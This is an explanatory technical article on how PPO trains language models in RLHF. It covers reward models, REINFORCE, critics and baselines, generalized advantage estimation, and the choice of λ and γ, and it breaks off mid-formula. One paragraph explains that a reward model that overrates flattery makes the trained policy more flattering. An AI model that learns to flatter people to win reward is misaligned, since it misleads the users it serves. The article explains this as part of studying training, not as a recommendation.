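# Proximal Policy Optimization in RLHF: how the actor and the critic train a language model

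## What does PPO do in training a language model on human preferences?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn higher rewards. OpenAI began using PPO on language models in 2019, and it became the usual algorithm for the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model toward responses that people prefer. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good response but most people can tell which of two responses is better.

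In RLHF, PPO changes a language model's weights in small steps so that its responses score higher. Developers supply the model, the prompts and the function that scores responses, and PPO does not check whether that function scores them well.

PPO trains the language model, called the policy or actor, together with a second network called the critic or value function. The critic predicts from an unfinished response how much reward the finished response will earn. It is used only during training.

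### Text generation as a decision process

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

The standard way to describe step-by-step choices of this kind in reinforcement learning is as a Markov decision process, and text generation fits it easily. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model, with weights $\theta$, which gives a probability distribution over actions. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

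Text is easier than robotics in one respect: appending a token always gives the same new text, whereas a robot that pushes off with one leg may slip, so the same action can lead to different states. All the randomness in a single response comes from sampling, unless the model runs commands or calls tools, because the replies also enter its context. Text is hard because there are so many possible responses. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI used in its first experiments of this kind had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations 24 tokens long, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ different continuations of one prompt. Training can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

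In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) treated each token as a time step, but their scoring function gave only an outcome reward, which is a score that comes at the end, for the complete summary. They also set the discount factor $\gamma$, which can make later rewards count for less, to 1, so rewards were not discounted.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe nearly the same arrangement as a "bandit" environment, in which the model receives a prompt, produces a whole response as if it were one action, and gets a reward that ends the episode. Both descriptions fit the training run. The token-level one matters for PPO because the critic makes predictions about partial responses, which the bandit description doesn't include.

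### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, with a three-stage method that later writers call classic RLHF.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This gives reinforcement learning a reasonable starting point. But imitation alone is limited, because ideal answers are slow to write and, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write a perfect one.

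Comparisons are the raw material of the next stage, which trains a reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so one reading of a prompt yields a lot of data. To build the reward model, OpenAI took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

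$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the model has the order wrong. The loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden quality and only the difference in quality determines how often people choose one response over another.

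Under that assumption, adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues chose a level by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

Absolute grades would avoid the problem, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people struggled to give fine-grained grades consistently. Ziegler and colleagues instead asked labelers to pick the best of four responses and used a four-way version of the loss. Comparisons are noisy too. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. That accuracy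 is respectable given how much people disagree, but the last stage still optimizes a score that doesn't match the labelers' choices on more than a quarter of comparisons.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with PPO. OpenAI used about 31,000 further prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy. The reward also includes a KL penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Because the reward model scores responses in place of the labelers, training can use far more responses than people could read. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses in PPO training, with only 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks and 60,000 for summarization.

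### The simplest policy gradient

PPO is an elaboration of a much simpler method, and most of its parts make sense only as repairs to that method. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that make the average reward as large as possible. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, and writing $R(y)$ for the total reward of a response $y$, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y).$$

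Ordinary neural network training would compute how the reward changes with each weight and follow that slope. Here the slope does not run through the reward, since sampling a token is a discrete jump and a score attached to finished text has no derivative with respect to the weights that produced the text. But the weights do determine how *probable* each response is, and that has a derivative. Using the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$,

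$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \big].$$

The sum over $10^{113}$ responses has become an average over responses that the policy itself generates, and a few samples are enough to estimate an average. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

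$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the longer derivation for environments where chance also affects the next state. The probabilities of the next state drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the weights.

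The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make a token more probable. The reward sets how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. REINFORCE therefore makes every token in a response more probable if the response's reward is positive and less probable if it is negative. It doesn't use any information about why the response scored well, so the reward can come from any procedure that returns a number, such as a reward model or a program that checks a mathematical answer.

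REINFORCE's gradient estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong on any given batch. Suppose a response is a single token, A or B, and the policy gives A a probability of 90% and B a probability of 10%. B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0. The correct gradient on B's raw score inside the model is 0.09. On average, nine samples in ten are A and contribute 0, and one in ten is B and contributes 0.9. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the pairwise loss or the average gradient, but each sample of A now contributes −1 and each sample of B contributes 9.9. A small batch that happens to contain only A will therefore lower B's score, even though B is the better answer.

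Real responses make the gradient noisier because they run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and REINFORCE in this form gives every token the same credit. If a good summary contains one false word, training reinforces that word too. PPO uses a critic to reduce this noise. The critic predicts the reward, and training then uses the difference between the actual reward and the prediction.

Step size is a separate problem. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the weights, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) notes that it doesn't show how large a step is safe. In supervised learning, one bad step is usually recoverable because the next batch comes from the same fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the policy damaged by that step generates the next batch. Developers are also tempted to take large steps, because generating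 responses takes a lot of computation and they want to update several times on each batch. According to the 2017 PPO paper, repeated updates on the same batch with the plain policy gradient often cause "destructively large policy updates". PPO addresses this with clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set proportion away from its value when the policy generated the batch.

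### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Clipping replaced a more rigorous method that takes more computation, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), introduced in the 2015 paper. TRPO constrains each update so that the new policy differs from the old one by no more than a fixed amount, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The paper proves that an idealized version of the procedure never makes the policy worse. The proof requires very small steps, so the practical algorithm relaxes the idealized procedure. In that form, TRPO trained policies with tens of thousands of parameters to swim, hop and walk in simulation and to play Atari games from the screen image.

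TRPO is awkward to run because each update requires solving a constrained problem with second-order approximations. It also doesn't work with some common features of neural networks, including dropout and the sharing of layers between policy and critic. PPO still aims to keep the new policy close to the old one, but it drops the constraint so that it can use ordinary gradient ascent. Much of its appeal was that it took little code. In published tests on 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30. At the end of training, another method, ACER, performed best in 28 games and PPO in 19.

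In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, two years after the original PPO paper, which did not deal with language. When the task was to continue a passage in a given style, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, because the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and people preferred their summaries to human-written ones. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to models of up to 175 billion parameters and to a wide range of instructions. Labelers preferred the outputs of its smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full-size GPT-3.

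Liu and colleagues attribute PPO's dominance in early RLHF to its ability to use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts. Familiarity probably helped too. All three language papers came from OpenAI, where PPO was the default algorithm, and John Schulman co-wrote the TRPO, PPO and InstructGPT papers.

In late 2026 PPO no longer holds that position in open work. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with a critic-free method called GRPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for agents as well. However, some agent training uses critics again. *T1* (2026) uses PPO with a full-size critic to train agents that work in a computer terminal. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous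 Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a critic-based method related to PPO that helped train the open model GLM-5.2.

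## Why does the policy need a critic?

REINFORCE scales every update by the full reward. If all the responses to a prompt score between 9 and 10, most of that reward is common to all of them and carries no information about which was better. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes the common part.

### Value, action-value and advantage

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a paper on simulated robots whose method PPO later adopted, set out the standard definitions. The value of a state is the average total reward from that point on if the policy $\pi$ chooses all the remaining actions. The action-value is the same average once the next action is fixed. The advantage is the difference between them:

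$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l \ge 0} r_{t+l} \,\Big|\, s_t\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l \ge 0} r_{t+l} \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\Big], \qquad A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi.$$

With an outcome reward and no KL penalty, $V^\pi(s_t)$ is the average score of the responses the policy would write from the prefix $s_t$, which is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The chosen token $a_t$ determines the next state, so $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$ is the value of the prefix with $a_t$ added.

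For example, a model might be partway through an algebra problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It solves the problem in 60% of continuations, so the value is 0.6. The next token should be a minus sign. The policy writes a minus sign 80% of the time and a plus sign 20% of the time. Only 10% of continuations after a plus sign reach the correct answer, so the plus sign has an action-value of 0.1 and an advantage of −0.5. The minus sign must have an action-value of 0.725 for the average to be 0.6, so its advantage is 0.125.

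The two advantages sum to zero when each is weighted by its token's probability. The same is true in any state, because the value is the average of the action-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An advantage therefore measures how much better or worse a token is than the policy's average choice. A correct token that the policy almost always writes has an advantage close to zero.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

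Let $b(s_t)$ be any number that depends on the text so far but not on the token about to be sampled. Its average contribution to the policy gradient at that token is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all the possible next tokens always sum to 1, so that sum has no slope. The same is true at every token, and therefore

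$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R(y) - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the current token, but $b$ doesn't have to be a good prediction. If $b$ were the response's own reward, every term would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a looser condition that is also sufficient. The baseline may use outside information, such as a reference answer, as long as it is independent of the current token given the text so far.

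A small example shows how much a baseline can help. A policy has one parameter, the logit $z$, and picks response 1 with probability $\sigma(z)$ and response 2 otherwise. At $z = 0$, each response has a probability of 0.5, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is 0.5 for response 1 and −0.5 for response 2. The reward is 10 for response 1 and 9 for response 2, so the correct gradient of the expected reward is 0.25. The table gives the gradient estimate from sampling each response.

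| Baseline | Estimate from response 1 | Estimate from response 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |
| 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | −5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |

Without a baseline, whichever response the policy samples becomes more likely, and the gradient estimate is about twenty times too large. Averaging would eventually fix this, but it takes 361 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient. With a baseline of 9.5, one sample gives the exact gradient. A baseline of 20 leaves the mean correct but makes the estimate noisier than having no baseline, so a badly wrong critic can do harm even where the proof applies.

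A baseline of 9.5 cuts the variance to zero only because the two responses are equally likely. If the policy picks response 1 with a probability of 90%, the value is 9.9, and using it as the baseline cuts the variance from 7.45 to 0.06. A baseline of 9.1 would cut it to zero. The value is therefore not quite the best baseline, and Schulman and colleagues claim only that weighting by the true advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance". But the value is easy to interpret as a baseline, since responses that score above the policy's average become more likely and the rest become less likely.

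### What a learned critic adds to a constant

A running average of past rewards works badly as a baseline when prompts differ in difficulty, though it would work well for two responses to the same prompt. If the policy solves one problem 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, a constant baseline of 0.5 raises the probability of nearly everything the policy writes for the easy problem and lowers the probability of nearly everything it writes for the hard one. A critic that predicts 0.95 and 0.05 for these problems gives a routine success on the easy problem a weight of only 0.05 and a rare success on the hard one a weight of 0.95.

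Averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt also corrects for difficulty, without a critic. But it gives one number for the whole response, while a critic makes a prediction at every prefix. In the algebra problem, an accurate critic would predict 0.6 before the wrong sign and 0.1 after it, and that drop locates the mistake within a single rollout. Sampling new continuations from each prefix and counting the successes could also estimate these values, but with ten continuations per prefix, a 1,000-token response would need 10,000 extra completions. A critic produces all 1,000 predictions in one pass over the text.

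This finer credit is another kind of noise reduction. REINFORCE also lowers the probability of the wrong sign on average, because responses that contain it fail more often, but it needs many responses before this pattern stands out from their other differences. The problem gets worse as responses get longer. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of the REINFORCE gradient that grows in proportion to the number of tokens, assuming that no single token's gradient is too large.

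Some robotics algorithms train the policy by differentiating through the critic's predictions. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nobody has explored this approach for language models, where existing methods use the critic only to reduce variance.

Schulman and colleagues tested whether predictions should depend on the state by comparing a learned value function with a simpler baseline, the batch's average return at each time step. The value function gave the best results when a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, and it helped at every setting they tried when a two-legged one learned to stand up. However, they ran only five trials per condition, and the robots' states had about thirty dimensions, which makes them a far easier input than text. The evidence on language models is less encouraging. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026)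 estimated true values by sampling continuations and found that these values change sharply from one part of a response to another, while the critic's predictions stay comparatively flat. Such a critic can still correct for the prompt's difficulty, but it gives much less of the token-level credit that is supposed to distinguish it from simpler baselines.

### How the critic differs from the reward model

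In RLHF the critic is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number at each position. The simplest way to train it is to have it predict, from every prefix, the reward that the finished response went on to earn:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - R(y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. Predicting the average reward minimizes the expected squared error. If seven in ten continuations of a prefix earn 1 and the others earn 0, the loss is lowest at 0.7. *TPPO* (2026) points out that with such 0-or-1 rewards, the critic estimates the probability that the policy that generated the data will succeed. The same long prefix almost never appears twice in training, so the critic has to generalize across similar prefixes.

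The reward model is usually a language model with a single-number output too, and it is easy to confuse the two.

| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | People's comparisons of finished responses | The policy's own responses and the rewards they earned |
| Input | A prompt and a finished response | A prompt and any part of a response |
| Output | A score for that response | The average reward to expect if the policy finishes it |
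| Period of training | Before reinforcement learning | Throughout reinforcement learning |
| Use | Scoring each finished response | Computing the advantage of each token |

Reward models score only complete responses because those are what annotators judge. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that people are unlikely to give feedback on incomplete sentences, and that the resulting delay in feedback makes the policy harder to train. The critic partly makes up for this by using the final score to provide a training signal throughout the response.

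The reward model's score for a finished response doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The critic predicts reward from an unfinished response, so the correct prediction depends on which policy will finish it. Half a proof may have a value of 0.9 if a strong policy continues it and 0.1 if a weak one does. The critic also has to predict any other reward still to come, including any KL penalty, which the reward model's score leaves out.

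Errors in the reward model and errors in the critic have different effects. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, more training makes the policy more flattering, and a perfect critic would only speed this up. If the critic is used only as a baseline, its errors make the gradient noisier, but the gradient still points toward higher reward on average. A critic can be just as useful when a program that checks answers replaces the reward model.

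### How the actor and the critic train each other

Actor-critic methods are much older than language models. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two simple adaptive units to balance a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart reached the end of its track. One unit learned which way to push the cart, and the other, the "adaptive critic element", learned to turn the occasional failure signal into a continuous evaluation. Konda and Tsitsiklis later proposed a class of actor-critic methods with convergence guarantees in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (1999). They also pointed out that methods without a critic estimate each gradient independently of earlier estimates, whereas a critic accumulates information from past episodes.

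After the reward model scores a batch of the actor's responses, PPO uses the critic's predictions to convert the scores into an advantage for each token. It uses these advantages to update the actor, then trains the critic on the same responses. The updated actor generates the next batch.

Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages with the critic as it was before it trained on the current batch. If they used the updated critic and it fitted the batch perfectly, its predictions would match the rewards, every advantage would be zero, and the actor would learn nothing from the data. In *T1*, the critic trains first at each step, but the actor receives the predictions the critic made before that update, which avoids this problem.

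Each network's training data thus depends on the other, and the critic's predictions can be out of date because it is always learning about an earlier version of the policy. Suppose the policy in the algebra example learns never to write the plus sign, which raises the value of the prefix from 0.6 to 0.725. A critic that still predicts 0.6 will give the minus sign a positive advantage, even though the policy no longer has an alternative. If the critic is only a baseline, the effect averages out and adds some noise. But if training also substitutes the critic's later predictions for actual rewards, as PPO often does, such errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. The critic then has to learn from the next batch, which the misdirected policy writes.

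The critic's inputs change as well as its targets. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes a critic that fits one batch well and then, without forgetting what it learned, becomes unreliable as the policy moves to states that the batch did not contain. Some implementations save memory by having the actor and the critic share most of their layers. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that both losses then also alter the same internal features, so each network's training disturbs the other's.

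The classic remedy is to make the actor change more slowly than the critic. The convergence proof in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) requires the actor's step size to shrink toward zero relative to the critic's, so that the policy is almost stationary while the critic catches up. It also assumes that the critic is linear in its features. Language model training meets neither condition, though it often keeps a weaker version of the idea. For example, Wei and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to 2.5 times the actor's in their mathematics experiments. PPO's limits on each policy update also help, because they slow changes in the values the critic is learning to predict.

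A value estimator can keep up with a changing policy, at least in some settings. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trained a small value estimator alongside the policy and, every 40 steps, compared its predictions with the average reward of eight new responses per prompt. The estimator's accuracy stayed stable throughout training. But it used the policy's internal states, which change whenever the policy does, and a separate critic doesn't have access to them.

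## How do the critic's predictions become a signal for each token?

PPO needs an advantage estimate for every token. It could subtract the critic's prediction at that token from the reward the response eventually earned, but that estimate also includes the randomness of every token sampled afterward. The critic makes predictions at later points in the response too, and a rise in its prediction just after a token is some evidence that the token helped. Venkatraman and colleagues give a critic two roles. It supplies a baseline, and its predictions can replace the reward still to come, which is known as bootstrapping.

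Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from a 2015 robotics paper by Schulman and colleagues, combines actual rewards with the critic's predictions of future rewards. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them.

### The temporal-difference residual

The building block of GAE is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with token $t$, $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. After the response ends there is no more reward to predict, so $V$ is 0 there. With an outcome reward and $\gamma = 1$, the residual of every token except the last is simply the change in the critic's prediction when that token joins the text. The last token's residual is the final reward minus the last prediction. (RLHF usually adds a small KL penalty to $r_t$ at every token.)

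If the critic is exactly right, the residual of any token before the last equals that token's advantage, because the value of the prefix ending in that token is the token's action-value. For 0-or-1 rewards, *TPPO* describes this advantage as the change in the probability of eventual success.

Errors in the critic's predictions cause errors in the residuals. *TPPO* examines a response in which the model falsely claims "The only solution is x=0". The probability of success, estimated from sampled continuations, fell by 0.992 across this step, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Training on those residuals alone would have made the false claim slightly more likely.

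### Looking further ahead

One way to rely less on the critic is to wait several tokens before consulting it again. Adding up $k$ residuals, each discounted by its distance, gives the $k$-step estimate:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1} = \Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}\Big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

Each prediction in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If $k$ reaches the end of the response, the last prediction is 0, and the estimate becomes the actual return minus the baseline.

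The formula also shows where bias comes from. Let $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error at a prefix. With $\gamma = 1$, the average of the $k$-step estimate, given the text so far and the chosen token, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t^{(k)} \mid s_t, a_t\big] = A^\pi(s_t, a_t) - e(s_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

The error $e(s_t)$ is the same whichever token the policy picks, so it acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average gradient. But the error at $s_{t+k}$ can depend on the token. For example, if the critic overrates prefixes that contain confident wording, tokens that lead to such wording get too much credit, and a larger batch doesn't correct this.

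Schulman and colleagues note that the bias generally shrinks as $k$ grows, because discounting reduces the weight of the later prediction. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, so the bias shrinks only if $k$ reaches the end of the response or if the critic is more accurate later on, which is plausible once most of the answer is written.

### The weighted average

GAE avoids choosing one $k$ by averaging all of them, with weights that fall by a factor of λ at each step. For a response with $D$ tokens left, counting the current one, Wei and colleagues set the weights $w_k$ as follows:

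$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\, \hat A_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = (1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1} \ \text{ for } k < D, \qquad w_D = \lambda^{D-1}.$$

The final term uses the full return and takes whatever weight is left over, so the weights sum to 1.

This average has a much simpler form. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks at least $l+1$ steps ahead, always with the factor $\gamma^l$. The weights of those estimates sum to

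$$(1-\lambda)\big(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots + \lambda^{D-2}\big) + \lambda^{D-1} = \lambda^l,$$

and therefore

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{D-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Software can compute all the advantages in one pass over the response instead of computing the sum separately for each token. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, gives the usual shortcut, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$. The program starts at the last token, where the advantage equals the residual, and works backward.

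Setting λ to 0 leaves only the token's own residual. Setting it to 1 gives the return minus the critic's prediction, which for an outcome reward with $\gamma = 1$ is

$$\hat A_t = R(y) - V(s_t).$$

When λ = 1 and the rollout runs to its end, the critic is only a baseline. In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues ran policies for fixed segments much shorter than an episode. They used the critic's prediction at the end of each segment in place of the rewards that would have followed, so their estimate includes some bootstrapping even at λ = 1.

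### A four-token example

Suppose a response has four tokens and earns a reward of 1 at the last token. The critic makes one prediction before each token, and these are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 in order. With $\gamma = 1$, the calculation is as follows.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before the token | Residual (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
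| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The backward pass at λ = 0.95 starts with 0.2 for token 4. Token 3 gets 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.69, token 2 gets −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.69 ≈ 0.36, and token 1 gets 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3555 ≈ 0.44. The weighted average gives the same answer. For token 1, the one-, two-, three- and four-step estimates are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the last has 86% of the weight.

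PPO makes token 2 less likely at λ = 0 and more likely at λ = 1. The sign of its advantage changes at exactly λ = 0.5.

At λ = 0, the advantage of token 2 is negative because the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 before the token to 0.3 after it. If both predictions are right, token 2 lowered the chance of success, and the response succeeded only because the third token was good. At λ = 1, the advantage is positive because it compares the actual success with the 0.6 predicted before token 2. This calculation doesn't use the prediction of 0.3, so token 2 also gets credit for the effect of the third token.

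That credit is misleading in a single response but correct on average. If the critic is right, 30% of continuations after token 2 succeed and give the token an advantage of 0.4, while 70% fail and give it −0.6. The average is −0.3, the same as the λ = 0 estimate. Individual estimates are noisy, however, and it takes about 21 continuations to bring the typical error of their average down to 0.1.

Now suppose the critic's prediction after token 2 is wrong, and the true chance of success at that point is 0.7. Token 2 then has a true advantage of 0.1. The λ = 1 estimates average 0.1, but the λ = 0 estimate is −0.3 every time, so PPO keeps discouraging a good token until the critic improves.

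When λ = 1, rewards are 0 or 1, and the critic's predictions stay between 0 and 1, every token's advantage is at least zero in a successful response and at most zero in a failed one. The critic can change only the size of the credit or blame. In the algebra problem where a wrong sign cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, a failed response gives the wrong sign an advantage of −0.6 and the next token −0.1. PPO therefore puts most of the blame on the mistake and little on the tokens that follow it, even without bootstrapping.

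### Why λ and γ cause different kinds of bias

The residuals can also be read as a new set of rewards, one per token. In the example, the rewards become 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The new rewards add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the first prediction. Schulman and colleagues show that GAE is the discounted sum of these rewards, with $\gamma\lambda$ as the discount factor.

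With a perfect critic, a token's full average effect on success appears in its own residual. The later residuals average zero whichever token was chosen, so they add only noise, and a λ below 1 can shrink them without biasing the estimate. An imperfect critic's predictions may not reflect the effect until several tokens later. A low λ then discards part of the real effect along with the noise, which biases the estimate.

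Lowering λ can greatly reduce the noise in the estimate. With a perfect critic, later residuals are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If 1,000 residuals had equal variances, the first token's estimate would have about 1% as much variance at λ = 0.95 as at λ = 1.

A discount factor below 1 changes which responses count as good. Suppose a policy can give a quick answer of 10 tokens that is right half the time, or reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the quick answer has a value of 0.5 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.50 at the start, and the long one has a value of 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33. Even with a perfect critic, PPO would favor the less accurate answer, because discounting biases its estimate of the gradient of undiscounted reward.

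Schulman and colleagues accepted some of this bias to reduce noise. Their two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They suggest that λ could be lower than $\gamma$ because lowering λ adds much less bias when the critic is reasonably accurate. However, they found that λ = 0 led to too much bias and poor performance.

### Why language model training usually sets γ to 1

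A walking robot gets a reward at every step for its forward speed, so a discount still leaves plenty of nearby reward. In most language model training, the only task reward comes at the end, and a discount mainly makes that reward smaller for longer responses. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that $\gamma = 1$ is common because it avoids penalizing long completions. Lambert gives another reason, which is that RLHF episodes are short. This reason is weaker for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens, but a discount would also penalize their longer responses more.

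Sometimes developers want that penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a discount to shorten answers to grade-school mathematics problems. On average, answers from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct became 22% shorter and those from Llama 3 8B-Instruct 13% shorter, with no significant change in accuracy. These were favorable settings, because the discounts were chosen only from those that matched or beat the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. In a separate sweep with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting shortened responses further but could lower accuracy.

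*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a different discount factor for each type of reward. A low $\gamma$ worked well for a repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens responsible. Too low a $\gamma$ for the correctness reward hurt performance. The model also switched approaches more often, quickly giving up on any that did not seem to lead straight to a correct answer. This fits the fact that a low $\gamma$ can give a quick success a higher expected discounted reward than a more likely one that takes longer.

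PPO can still favor some response lengths over others when $\gamma$ is 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when λ is below 1 and the loss averages over a response's tokens, PPO favors shorter responses if the reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative. At λ = 0.95, the weights on the final residual sum to at most 20, however long the response is. Averaging over 100 tokens therefore leaves about ten times as much of that residual per token as averaging over 1,000. An accurate critic would weaken the effect, since it would usually have predicted most of the reward before the last token.

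### How far the final reward reaches

Lambert describes λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models, and NVIDIA's guide uses it too. With an outcome reward and $\gamma = 1$, the formula for GAE becomes

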